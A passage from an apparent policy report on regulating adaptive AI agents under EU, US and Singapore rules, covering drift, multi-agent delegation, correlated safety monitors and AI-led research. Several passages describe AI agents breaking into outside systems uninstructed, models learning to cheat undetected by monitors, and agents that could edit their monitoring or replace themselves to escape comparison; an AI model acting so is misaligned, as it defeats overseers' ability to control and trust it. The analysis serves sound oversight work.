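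The provider must also investigate, and until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This rule presupposes that the system stays the same unless an investigator changes it, but an agent that keeps learning after the incident could overwrite the evidence by itself. The provider should therefore be able to save a copy of the agent's weights, memory, permissions and code as soon as something goes wrong.

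Most older systems are exempt from these duties until their design changes significantly. A recital to the Act equates such a change with a substantial modification. The definition of that term refers to an initial conformity assessment, but many of these older systems never had one, so their providers have no baseline for deciding what is new.

The exemption is especially unsuited to learning systems. If an older agent was built to learn, its provider can argue that the design is unchanged, however much the behaviour has changed. But a provider that redesigns the agent to make it safer may lose the exemption. The law therefore gives owners of old systems a reason to tolerate drift and put off improvements. The Commission could reduce the damage by stating in its guidelines that a system keeps the exemption after corrective safety updates but loses it if its behaviour goes beyond the original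 design limits.

### Self-evolving machines

The rules for machinery rely less on deciding whether a change is substantial than on limiting what the machine may change. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) identified two gaps in the old machinery law: software updates that alter a machine's behaviour after sale, and the difficulty of fully assessing the risks of machine learning before sale.

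Under the Machinery Regulation that followed, the European Union requires manufacturers to assess hazards from the "intended evolution" of a machine's self-evolving behaviour, if they are foreseeable at the time of sale. The control system of such a machine must also meet three conditions:

- It must not cause the machine to act beyond its defined task and movement space.
- It must allow the recording of data on safety-related decisions by software-based safety systems, and somebody must keep these data for one year.
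- It must be possible at all times to correct the machine in order to maintain its inherent safety.

The limit on task and movement space is the most useful of these for an autonomous system because it applies whatever the machine has learned, even if no one can explain what it learned. A warehouse robot can learn a faster route to a shelf, but it must stay within its defined area. The network agent has no movement space, but a fixed list of switches could serve the same purpose.

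A separate rule protects the safety functions. Even while the machine is learning, neither it nor its operators may change settings or rules if the change could lead to a hazardous situation. The robot therefore may not learn to save time by stopping closer to people.

The other two conditions are weaker than they look. One year of decision records can miss the start of a slow change, as can the six months of logs under the AI Act. The Regulation does, however, require a log of safety software versions and interventions to be kept for five years. The duty to allow correction goes further than the rules on stopping, but the Regulation does not define correction. Retraining a model may take days, so the manufacturer would probably have to keep an earlier, tested version ready to reinstall.

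The Regulation defines substantial modification more narrowly than the AI Act does. An unplanned physical or digital change qualifies only if it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and also requires either new protective equipment that involves modifying the safety control system or extra measures for stability or mechanical strength. An update that makes a robot more dangerous may therefore not qualify if the owner can solve the problem by lowering the robot's speed. The Machinery Regulation Editorial Group, which is drafting official guidance on this definition, reported "slow progress" in April 2026 (*Status report following Editorial Group meeting on 09.04.2026*, 2026).

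The Regulation does not define "self-evolving". On a narrow reading, the term covers only systems that keep learning after sale. Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, favours a broad reading that includes any trained model, even one whose weights are fixed after training. It argues that the unpredictability that worries regulators comes from machine learning itself, whenever the learning happens.

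The difference matters for the warehouse robot's person detector, which is probably a frozen neural network. Gowling WLG's *UK machinery legislation* explains that the Regulation lists products that always need outside assessment, including self-evolving safety components based on machine learning and machines with such systems built in. The Machinery Expert Group's *Draft MEG meeting minutes* (2026) confirm that the manufacturer cannot avoid this assessment. The frozen detector belongs on the list under the broad reading but not under the narrow one. Under the narrow reading, it may also fall outside the AI Act's high-risk class for products, because that class depends on outside assessment.

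The wording favours the narrow reading. The list already specifies "machine learning approaches", so "self-evolving" would add almost nothing if it covered every trained model. The duty to assess an evolution during the machine's lifecycle also makes little sense for a model that cannot evolve. But the broad reading fits the purpose of the law better, since a detector that fails to recognise a kneeling worker is dangerous whether or not it is still learning. Until a court decides, a careful manufacturer would seek outside assessment for any learned safety function, because getting a certificate it didn't need would cost less than selling a product that turned out to be unlawful.

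That certificate covers less than a buyer might expect, because the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets* (2026) tell assessors to examine only the embedded self-evolving system, not the complete machine. An assessor could approve the detector without checking whether the robot can brake in time after a warning. Official guidance may settle some of these points, but the drafting group had still not fully approved the draft on AI safety functions in November 2026, according to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*.

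### Can an agent comply if nobody can trace its drift?

Nannini and colleagues base their conclusion that high-risk agents with untraceable drift cannot currently comply on roughly this argument:

1. A high-risk system must meet the requirements on logging, oversight, accuracy and robustness while it is in use, and not only on the day of its assessment.
2. A provider can demonstrate this only if it can show that the system's behaviour stays within the assessed limits, and can detect when it does not.
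3. If nobody records an agent's tools, memory and rules in a form that allows a replay, the provider cannot distinguish drift from ordinary variation.
4. The provider of such an agent therefore cannot demonstrate compliance, and may not place it on the EU market.

The third premise relies on the fact that language models may answer the same request differently on two occasions. If the agent chooses an unusual switching sequence on Tuesday, the cause may be chance or something it stored in memory on Monday. Without a record of the memory, nobody can repeat Tuesday's decision with and without Monday's entry. Nannini and colleagues write that substantial modification then becomes "unmeasurable by design".

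They wrongly call the high-risk requirements "already binding". In April 2026 those requirements did not yet apply, and for the network agent they will not apply until December 2027. Their conclusion is therefore a forecast about agents that companies will sell from then on. The error doesn't affect the rest of their argument.

A more serious objection is that the conclusion may be true only by definition. If "untraceable" means that the provider cannot detect the drift at all, such an agent fails any duty to detect it. The claim matters only if many real agents drift in this way. Nannini and colleagues seem to think they do, since they say no one has yet published adequate methods for evaluating drift where several agents work together. But they also cite a study by Rath that found such drift measurable, although it did not progress steadily and current monitoring tools are not built to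 catch it.

The second and third premises also use different standards. A provider can detect that behaviour has changed without tracing the cause. A hospital can notice that a surgeon's complication rate has doubled without knowing why, and can stop her from operating while it finds out. The network agent's provider could likewise give the agent the same test situations every week and compare the results, even without a usable record of the agent's memory. The provider has to trace the cause afterwards, when it needs to correct the fault or decide whether an unplanned change caused it.

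A safety cage around the agent weakens the argument further, because the agent can then drift only within the assessed switches and loads. The agent could still become much less accurate within those limits, so the cage does not make it compliant, but it does reduce what the provider has to detect.

Nannini and colleagues also object that the Blue Guide's test presupposes a distinct change followed by a new release, whereas drift is continuous and an agent that changes at a customer's site never goes on sale again. They call this mismatch the deepest structural tension in the current rules. The lack of a new release matters little under the AI Act, because Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a substantial modification even if the system stays in use. Their point about continuous drift is stronger, because the provider needs a threshold to determine when small changes have added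 up to a substantial modification, and the Act does not set one.

They propose saving versions of the agent's tools, memory and rules at fixed intervals, comparing its behaviour with the baseline from the conformity assessment, and starting a reassessment automatically when the difference passes a set limit. A provider could test in three steps whether this works.

The provider would first measure ordinary variation by running unchanged copies of the agent through the same situations many times. If a copy handled 98% of 1,000 situations safely, a later score of 97.5% could easily be due to chance, but a score of 95% would be very unlikely to be. Next, the provider would plant known changes in other copies, such as a false memory about an alarm or an extra permission, and count how many the monitoring detects before the agent crosses an approved limit. If it detected 45 out of 50, the true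 detection rate would probably lie between 78% and 97%. Finally, the provider would let some copies work in a simulator for several months and check whether the monitoring detects drift that arises on its own.

If the monitoring caught nearly all the dangerous changes with few false alarms, the agent's drift would be detectable and Nannini and colleagues' argument would not apply to it. If the monitoring missed a third of those changes, their argument would apply, and the provider would have to switch off the agent's persistent memory or keep the agent out of high-risk uses.

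The test situations have to stay secret and the provider has to delete the tested copies, because an agent that remembered last month's test could pass this month's without being safe. The monitoring software must also run where the agent cannot edit it. Even then, the comparison works only while there is one continuing agent to compare with its baseline, so it fails if the agent trains a new model to replace itself.

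## AI systems that direct, check or build other AI systems

AI systems already direct, check and help build other AI systems, though an agent that trains its own successor is unusual. The network agent might hand parts of its task to other agents, such as one that forecasts demand and one that operates the switches. A separate AI system might monitor the agent's commands and block those that look dangerous. The company behind the agent's language model may have used an earlier model to write the training code and generate the training data.

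The AI Act's high-risk requirements cover AI systems that delegate to or check other AI systems, but only within a system that someone sells or uses for a high-risk purpose. Building another AI system happens earlier, at the company that trains the model, and falls mostly under newer laws on developers of the largest models.

### When agents delegate to agents

Suppose the network agent is preparing to take a line out of service overnight. It gets a forecast of the district's power demand from another vendor's agent, passes it to a planning agent and has a switching agent carry out the plan. The forecast is too low because it doesn't account for an approaching cold front, so the remaining line overloads and the district loses power. No person had read the forecast, because it passed only between agents.

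The AI Act has no special rules for teams of AI systems. Nannini and colleagues point out that it does not define "agent", because it regulates AI systems regardless of their internal structure. The nearest thing to a rule is in the European Commission's draft guidelines on classification, which treat several AI systems as one if their joint outputs materially influence a decision. The guidelines extend this to agents that "coordinate and interact through linked actions" if those actions together serve a high-risk purpose.

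The forecasting agent might be exempt if its vendor sold it separately, as software that only does preparatory work. It loses that exemption when its forecasts help determine which lines the team disconnects. An agent that only files the shift reports can stay exempt, because the draft allows this for functions that are "genuinely separable" from the high-risk system and don't feed into its decisions.

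Treating the four agents as one system closes a loophole in classification but makes oversight of the forecast less certain. Article 14 requires that people be able to interpret the system's output. A provider could argue that the combined system's output is the switching plan and that the forecast is an internal step nobody needs to be able to read. That argument should probably fail, because the engineer must also be able to detect anomalies, and she could hardly have detected this one without seeing the forecast. But the draft deals only with classification and does not settle the point.

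It also does not settle who the provider of the team is. A vendor that sells all four agents as a package is clearly the provider. If the network operator buys them separately and connects them, the operator may be the provider. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) says an organisation can take on a provider's duties by creating an agent for a high-risk purpose, even if it developed none of the technology. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which divides responsibility along the supply chain.

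Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with the suppliers of its components, covering the information and technical access they will give. This requirement assumes that people choose the suppliers. If the network agent finds a new forecasting service online and starts using it, there is no agreement and nobody has assessed the combination. The provider can prevent this by restricting the network agent to a fixed list of agents it may call.

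Gardhouse and colleagues describe such cases as a "many-hands problem". They argue that the Act assumes clearly separate roles, and that making providers disclose information does not solve fragmented responsibility. Their argument is only partly right for the power cut, because some company is legally the provider of the team and still has a provider's duties. But that company may be unable to find out why another company's forecast was wrong.

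The agents may also have been tested individually but not as a team. If each of ten handovers preserves the instruction 99% of the time, and the errors are independent, the chain preserves it only about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90).

### Tracing authority through the chain

American work on this problem focuses on agent identity. The *AI Agent Standards Initiative*, run by the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), relies on voluntary, industry-led standards. When it launched in February, the American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2026) reported that it would also support open-source protocols and research on agent security and identity. By early December, NIST had published principles, reports and plans, but apparently no finished standard for agents.

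*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) sets out the principles most relevant to delegation. As Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises them, every agent should have its own identity, distinct from the people it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. It should have as little access as possible, for a limited time, and should not be able to alter the record of its actions.

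Agents often use an employee's login. If the switching agent opens a switch with the engineer's login, the log will show that she opened it. @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*, a Japanese article on an earlier NIST post, describes a remedy called transaction tokens, which carry the details of an authorisation along a chain of requests. The software that controls the switches could then reject any command that goes beyond what the engineer allowed the network agent to do that evening, however many agents had passed it on.

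Such a check would also help against the "confused deputy" problem, in which a program uses its own permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them. The forecasting agent cannot open a switch, but it could send a message that leads the switching agent to open one. According to Biometric Update, preventing this requires combining several of NIST's principles, including basing access decisions on fixed rules instead of the agent's judgement. NIST acknowledges that current technology does not fully meet every principle, and it plans to publish a practice guide with worked examples.

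Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) in January and updated it to version 1.5 in May. Under the framework, organisations that use agents should assess and limit the risks beforehand and make people meaningfully accountable for what the agents do. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) reports that the May version added practices and case studies on multi-agent systems, third-party agents and automation bias. The framework creates no legal duties. In the power cut example, it would probably make the network operator accountable first, because the operator chose to connect the agents.

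A complete record would show that the engineer launched the network agent, which then called the forecasting agent. The forecast would still not be her fault, because she never saw the number that caused the failure. Blaming her because she started the chain would repeat the unfairness that Green found in oversight policies.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. Its manufacturer is liable for injuries caused by a defect, even if nobody noticed the defect and the manufacturer was not at fault. If a patient on a ventilator at home is harmed in a power cut and several companies are liable, she can claim the full amount from any one of them, and the companies can then divide the cost among themselves. She still has to prove the defect and that it caused the harm, although a court can ease that burden if the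 technology makes proof excessively difficult.

### Two monitors with the same blind spot

An AI supervisor can improve an agent's work without making it reliable. Gardhouse and colleagues describe a second round of Anthropic's vending experiment, with better models, better oversight tools and another agent acting as chief executive. Results at Anthropic's offices improved substantially. At the headquarters of the Wall Street Journal, the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Because several things had changed at once, the experiment does not show how much the supervising agent contributed, but that agent evidently failed to prevent these losses.

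A supervisor built from a similar model may well have similar weaknesses. How much this matters depends on how often two monitors miss the same thing. If each misses 10% of the network agent's dangerous commands and their misses are independent, both miss 10% × 10% = 1%. If the misses are correlated, the share that gets past both is

p² + ρ × p × (1 − p),

where p is the rate at which each monitor misses commands and ρ is the correlation between their misses. With p = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, this gives 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055, or 5.5%. In the terms of functional safety, the pair reduces the risk by a factor of about 18 instead of 100.

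A correlation of 0.5 could come from a shared blind spot. For example, about 5.3% of the dangerous commands might involve a substation whose recent rewiring neither monitor has information about, so both always miss them. If each monitor also misses a random 5% of the other dangerous commands, its total miss rate is 10%. The table shows what happens as the provider adds monitors of the same kind.

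| Monitors | Dangerous commands missed by all, if independent | Missed by all, with the shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.5% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.3% |

The third monitor catches almost nothing that the first two miss, and more monitors would help just as little. Adding a simple rule that caught half the commands in the blind spot, perhaps by requiring an up-to-date wiring plan, would reduce the share missed by two monitors to under 3%.

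More monitors also mean more false alarms. If each monitor wrongly stops 5% of harmless commands, independently of the others, and the agent issues 600 commands an hour, one monitor raises about 30 false alarms an hour and three raise about 85. The engineer in the earlier example could properly review 90 requests an hour, so the false alarms from three monitors would take up nearly all her time.

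To find out whether two monitors share a blind spot, the provider has to plant dangerous commands in a simulator and count those that get past both. Testing each monitor separately will not reveal a shared blind spot, because each misses 10% either way. Out of 1,000 planted commands, the provider should expect about 10 joint misses if the monitors are independent and about 55 if the correlation is 0.5. The planted commands must include situations that the models' makers did not think of, or the test will have the same blind spot.

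No major framework requires this count. A March 2026 NIST report found no widely accepted standards for monitoring tools, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Report Examines Barriers to Monitoring AI Systems*. NIST also found that organisations' logs are scattered across systems, which makes it harder to reconstruct what a monitor saw.

The most specific advice is in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). (US federal agencies have had to call AI "super intelligence" since September.) These voluntary practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but they may also apply to companies that deploy such agents. The agencies recommend limiting agents to intended communication channels so that the agents cannot coordinate without authorisation.

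National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises the advice that organisations should attack their own monitors to find weaknesses, keep agents away from the monitoring software and its logs, and assume that the text a monitor reads may contain an attack on the monitor. When investigating an incident, they should have people verify the key facts and cross-check them with models from a different family. Using a different family is sensible but does not guarantee independence, because companies train their models on much of the same public text.

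### Who checks the checker?

The monitor itself may be high-risk under the AI Act, because its purpose is to prevent dangerous switching and it could therefore count as a safety component. People would then have to be able to oversee the monitor as well as the agent.

If the network agent is too unreliable to work unchecked, and the monitor runs on the same kind of model, then the monitor presumably is too. A second monitor would need a third, and so on. The chain either never ends or stops at an AI system that nobody has checked. Either way, according to this argument, the operator has no sound basis for trusting any of the systems.

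The argument confuses how well a monitor works with how anyone knows that it works. A monitor that catches 90% of dangerous commands does so whether or not another system is watching it. The operator needs evidence of that rate, and it can get this by testing the monitor with planted dangerous commands, without running another monitor all night.

The chain can also end in a mechanism simple enough for engineers to verify, such as a current limiter. If the limiter blocks every command that would overload a line, the agent and both monitors can all fail without overloading the line. The limiter does not protect against dangers that no fixed limit covers.

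A person can end the chain where no simple mechanism is available, although earlier sections gave reasons not to expect too much of her. She does this best if she doesn't have to judge every command. For example, an engineer could spend an hour each week reviewing the commands that the monitors disagreed about and a random sample of those they approved. She needs the original measurements for this, because if she reads only a monitor's summary, she will probably miss whatever that monitor missed.

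A human overseer also cannot be the final safeguard when a failure leaves her too little time to respond. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that participants in a NIST workshop raised this concern, and that NIST plans guidance on incidents involving autonomous agents.

The regress argument is hardest to answer for tasks where no simple mechanism can tell a good result from a bad one and people struggle to do so. Switching commands are easier to check because conventional software can calculate their electrical effects. Deciding whether a newly trained language model is safe is much closer to the hardest kind of task, and AI companies now give part of that work to other models.

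### When AI does the research

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September, according to a securities filing cited by Infobae (2026).

When an older AI model helps build a new one, its errors can reach the new model through the training data, the training code or the tests that decide whether the new model is good enough. The tests matter most, because a flawed test can hide errors in the data or code. If the older model writes both the code and the tests, its blind spots affect both.

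In the EU, the relevant rules cover general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. The AI Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The model's developer must assess and reduce the risk, and can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025. Loss of control is one of four risks that every signatory must assess. The code defines this as people no longer being able to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and lists models that autonomously create or improve AI systems as one possible cause.

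Signatories also have to assign responsibility for risk within the company. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), the code divides this responsibility into risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance, and requires enough staff, money, information and computing power for each. So even if a model leads a research project, someone at the company has to be responsible for the risk.

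The Act is less clear about models used only inside the company that develops them. Most duties depend on placing a model on the market. A recital excludes a company's own model if the company uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A developer could claim this exclusion for a research model that only helps to train other models. The AI Office could reply that the model is essential to the product it helps to build, which seems the better reading when the model leads a quarter of the work.

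California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, directly addresses developers' internal use of their own models. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including the risk that a model they use internally circumvents their oversight. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use, normally every three months. The law also protects whistleblowers, who are important here because hardly anyone outside a company can observe how it uses its own models.

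New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and, as amended, largely follows California's text. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) lists a 72-hour deadline for reporting critical safety incidents and a maximum fine of $1 million for a first violation.

| Rules | Loss of control | Internal use | Deadline for reporting incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | One of four risks that signatories must assess | Unclear if the company never sells the model | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
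| California's SB 53 | Part of the definition of catastrophic risk | Published framework and regular summaries to the state | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much as in California | Much as in California | 72 hours |

The American laws have high thresholds. In California, a risk is catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The threshold for computing power creates another gap, since a company might use an efficient research model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations to build that model's successors without triggering the duties on internal use.

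None of these rules limits how much of the research a model may do, or requires a person to approve each step. The voluntary practices from NIST, NSA and CISA come a little closer to doing so. According to the National Law Review's summary, they recommend that an organisation start a training run only after a structured risk assessment and only if its leadership accepts the risk. One assessment can cover several runs, so a model might make many decisions between one human decision and the next.

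The practices also address a problem specific to building AI systems. If a monitor catches a model cheating during training and the company penalises everything the monitor flags, the model may learn to stop cheating or to cheat in ways the monitor misses. The agencies therefore recommend recovery procedures that neither reinforce the bad behaviour nor make it harder to detect.

### Reporting duties in practice

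In 2026, AI agents at leading companies broke into outside computer systems without being told to. These incidents tested reporting duties that had rarely been applied.

The three sets of rules would treat such a break-in differently. Under SB 53, a loss of control is a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury. If it causes neither, the developer may have to report it only if the model deceived the developer to get around its controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The EU code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, even if nobody is hurt.

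The voluntary American practices from NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident most broadly, as any significant uninstructed action by an agent that compromises the limits its operator has set, whether or not it affects anyone outside. They also define near-misses. An action does not count as uninstructed if an attacker caused it, for instance through a malicious message. In a chain of agents, investigators may therefore have to trace a message's origin before they can classify the incident.

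The practices recommend telling everyone whose systems an agent has compromised. Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the practices still leave victims dangerously exposed. The objection has merit because a company can ignore a voluntary practice, and a victim who does not know about a break-in cannot replace stolen passwords or check for damage.

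*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. On 16 November, the AI Office presented the Act's Advisory Forum with a review of technological developments, including the automation of AI research. The review shows that the AI Office is following the subject, but it has not led to specific rules.

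Uuk also describes an open letter from several policy organisations, members of the European Parliament and researchers, who complain that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify evaluation results and the use of computing power. For automated research, verification would have to go further, because an evaluation result means little if an unreliable model designed the evaluation.

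### Whom these laws bind

The laws on loss of control and internal use apply to the companies that develop models, while the laws on safety-critical systems apply to products and the organisations that use them. A fault that starts in automated research can pass from the developers to these organisations without either having a clear duty to look for it.

For example, a research model might generate training data in which a rare type of alarm is almost always false. The new language model learns from this data to discount that alarm. A vendor builds the network agent on the new model, and the network operator deploys the agent. When a genuine alarm of that type later occurs, the agent ignores it and three people die.

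SB 53 would probably not have required the developer to look for this fault, because three deaths are far below its threshold for a catastrophe. The EU code addresses risks on a similar scale. The AI Act's high-risk requirements apply to the agent, but they bind the vendor, who never saw the research model and may not know it exists. The operator has to assign competent people to oversee the agent, but its engineer has no reason to suspect that this alarm is a weak point.

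The AI Act requires the developer to give the vendor some documentation about the new model and to publish a summary of the model's training content. The summary must disclose the use of AI-generated data and the models that produced it, which could give the vendor a first indication that AI helped build the model. The Act has no comparable requirement to disclose that an AI system wrote the training code, chose the experiments or designed the tests.

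Functional safety is traditionally stricter. IEC 61508 has rules for the software tools that engineers use to build a safety function, and the strictest apply to tools whose output ends up in the finished program, such as compilers. Engineers must justify relying on such a tool and consider how its faults could get into the product. These rules would cover an AI system that writes a relay's software. They do not apply to the company that trained the agent's language model, because that model is not supposed to be part of a safety function.

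The vendor can close some of this gap with a contract that requires the developer to disclose which AI systems produced the training data, code and tests, and what people checked independently. A small vendor may lack the bargaining power to get this information from a large AI company. It can still test how the finished agent responds to every type of alarm on the network, including the rare ones, and connect the most dangerous alarms to an automatic function that the agent cannot override.

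## Human-centred design and management standards

Management-system standards deal with how a company organises its work on AI. That organisation affects testing, because a vendor will test its agent against rare alarms only if somebody at the company has that job and can hold back a release when the test goes badly. Human-centred design standards deal with how to build a system around the people who use it. The test results will help the network engineer only if she can use what the agent shows her.

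### Two meanings of "human-centred"

Engineers treat human-centred design as a process, and ISO 9241-210 is the main international standard for it. Under the standard, designers study the users, their tasks and their surroundings, specify what the users need, produce a design and evaluate it, repeating these steps until the design meets those needs. The network agent's designers would watch a night shift before drawing any screens. They might learn that the engineer spends most of a storm on the telephone, so an alert requiring 20 seconds of undivided attention will often go unread.

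A related standard, ISO 9241-11, defines usability as how effectively, efficiently and satisfactorily particular users can reach particular goals. The choice of goal matters for oversight. Suppose engineers using one approval screen decide in 8 seconds, like the screen and catch 60% of planted errors, while those using another need 20 seconds and find the work tiresome but catch 85%. The first screen is better if the goal is to clear a queue, and the second if the goal is to prevent power cuts. *Human oversight in the age of AI agents*, by the software company Speeki, warns that people tend to trust an agent too much when it speaks in the first person and has a consistent personality. A friendlier agent could therefore raise users' satisfaction while leading them to miss more errors.

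In policy, "human-centred" describes the aim of protecting people's rights and wellbeing. The OECD's non-binding AI principles, which governments adopted in 2019 and revised in 2024, call for respect for human rights and for safeguards such as human oversight. They also call for ways to override, repair or safely decommission systems that risk causing undue harm. The European Parliament and Council use "human-centric" in much the same sense in the first recital of the July 2026 amendment, linking it to health, safety and fundamental rights.

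The design process mostly concerns the engineer, but the policy aim is mostly about the households the line supplies. ISO prefers "human-centred" to "user-centred" partly to include people other than users, but a usability test with ten engineers reveals little about a patient on a ventilator at home. A vendor who advertises "human-centred AI" may have designed the screen carefully without doing any work on whom the agent disconnects.

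### Can automation and control both be high?

In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman plots automation and human control on separate axes, objecting to scales on which more automation always means less human control. A bicycle has high control and low automation, and an airbag has the reverse. A digital camera is high on both, because it sets focus and exposure automatically while the photographer chooses the subject and the moment and can change the settings. Shneiderman thinks designers should usually aim for high levels of both.

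Over several months, a doctor has considerable control over a pacemaker, though the patient has almost none. Shneiderman groups pacemakers with airbags because they act too fast for anyone to intervene. If the doctor sets a minimum of 60 beats a minute, the device waits one second for the heart to beat by itself and then sends a pulse. Nobody could approve each pulse, but the doctor chooses the minimum rate and, on many models, a maximum of perhaps 130 for when the patient exercises. She also reads the device's records at check-ups and can change its settings. She can control the device this way because a few numbers determine nearly everything it can do.

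Suppose the network agent may operate 40 switches, each either open or closed. It can then put the network into 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, configurations. The engineer may appear to have a high degree of control, with a preview of every plan, an undo command and a stop button, but unlike the doctor, she cannot tell from the settings what the agent might do. If the operator restricts the agent to 6 switches, only 64 configurations remain, and engineers can calculate beforehand which are safe. The agent still works alone within those limits, so automation and control are both high. The operator has given up breadth in what the agent can do, which neither of Shneiderman's axes measures.

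One possible objection is that the diagram hides conflicts by adding up different decisions. A photographer and a camera rarely compete because they decide different things, but when a person and a machine try to decide the same thing, one has to prevail. Before the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, software repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because of a faulty sensor reading while the pilots tried to raise it. The pilots had switches that could cut off the software, so a list of their controls would have suggested that they were in charge.

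Shneiderman treats the 737 MAX as a case of excessive automation. He can reply that a better design would have given the pilots real control, which is probably true of that aircraft. But if every such failure counts as bad design, no evidence could show that the two goals conflict. It is more useful to test the claim case by case, by measuring whether the person can bring about the result she wants in the time she has. The engineer cannot do so for the network fault that leads to harm after 30 seconds.

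### What a management certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001 is the main management-system standard for AI. According to the catalogue entry for ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), it applies to organisations of any size or sector that provide or use products or services involving AI. The network agent's vendor and the network operator could therefore both hold a certificate.

To earn a certificate, an organisation must assign roles, assess its AI risks, consider how its systems affect individuals and society, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. An annex lists 38 controls on matters such as data quality and suppliers. The organisation selects the controls it needs to address its risks and must justify leaving out the others. Auditors from a certification body then read documents, interview staff and sample records. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit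 every year.

None of this certifies a product. The iTeh standards catalogue's outline of a draft European standard on conformity assessment lists systems, data, designs, claims, organisations and persons as separate things that can be assessed. Certification bodies likewise assess management systems under ISO/IEC 17021-1 and products under ISO/IEC 17065. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, a company may not put the certification mark on its product in a way that suggests the product itself was certified.

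### Three frameworks compared

The AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST published in January 2023, is a voluntary guide with four parts: govern, map, measure and manage. Its treatment of oversight is mostly organisational. Speeki cites two items, which cover documenting clear roles and lines of communication, and defining, assessing and documenting human oversight processes. NIST does not certify anyone against the framework, but a statute can give it some legal effect. For example, Texas's 2025 AI law protects a company that finds its own violation through an internal review, provided the company substantially follows NIST's profile for generative AI or another recognised framework.

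EN 18286 is narrower and has more legal weight. It covers the quality management system that Article 17 of the AI Act requires of providers. In CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the draft that went to public enquiry, "quality" means compliance with the Act. In ISO 9001, the general quality-management standard, it includes what customers expect. Under the draft, customers' satisfaction with an agent that nobody can stop would have no bearing on its quality.

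| | ISO/IEC 42001 | NIST framework | EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Responsible development and use of AI | Management of AI risks to people, organisations and society | Compliance with the AI Act |
| What an assessor examines | The organisation's management system | No set object; organisations usually assess themselves | The provider's quality management system |
| Human oversight | Selectable controls and guidance | Oversight processes that the organisation defines and documents | Verifiable requirements for each AI system |
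| Legal effect | None by itself | None by itself, though some statutes refer to it | Presumption of conformity with Article 17 |

The Commission cited EN 18286 in October 2026 through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274 (Arthur Cox), which took effect on 14 October (Digital Policy Alert, 2026). The draft standard's table of the legal provisions it covers has no entry for Article 14, on human oversight. The standard therefore changes less for oversight than *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (CEN-CENELEC, 2026) suggested in July when it announced that "this standard changes everything".

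ISO/IEC 42001 has no such status, although CEN has adopted it as a European standard (*Information technology*, 2026). The AI Office indicated in May 2024 that the standard was not fully aligned with the Act, according to Adam Leon Smith in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. A comparison by BSI (2026) shows that it falls short of Article 17 because it doesn't cover reporting serious incidents, communicating with authorities or planning conformity assessment, and because its testing provisions apply to the organisation's processes, whereas the Act requires testing for each system.

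Under the draft of EN 18286, the provider must turn the law's oversight requirement into specific, unambiguous requirements for each system that can be verified or validated. Test plans need numerical limits or another suitable measure of success. The vendor of the network agent might require engineers to catch at least 85 of 100 planted errors in a simulator. The draft does not prescribe such a trial, and a vendor could choose an easier criterion, such as whether the stop button responds. But an authority could ask why the vendor chose that criterion, which is harder to do when the vendor has only promised "appropriate oversight".

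The draft also addresses some of the problems with agents that change. A provider needs procedures for finding and reviewing both planned and unintended modifications, and its definition of a failure should cover gradual shifts in performance where relevant. The draft suggests, but does not require, assessing the cumulative effect of predetermined changes. It does not specify how large a shift is acceptable.

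A provider can use EN 18286 without an outside certificate. For critical infrastructure, the provider checks its own quality management system as part of the conformity assessment. An outside audit would add some assurance, but the presumption of conformity depends on whether the provider meets the standard.

### Standards that are still drafts

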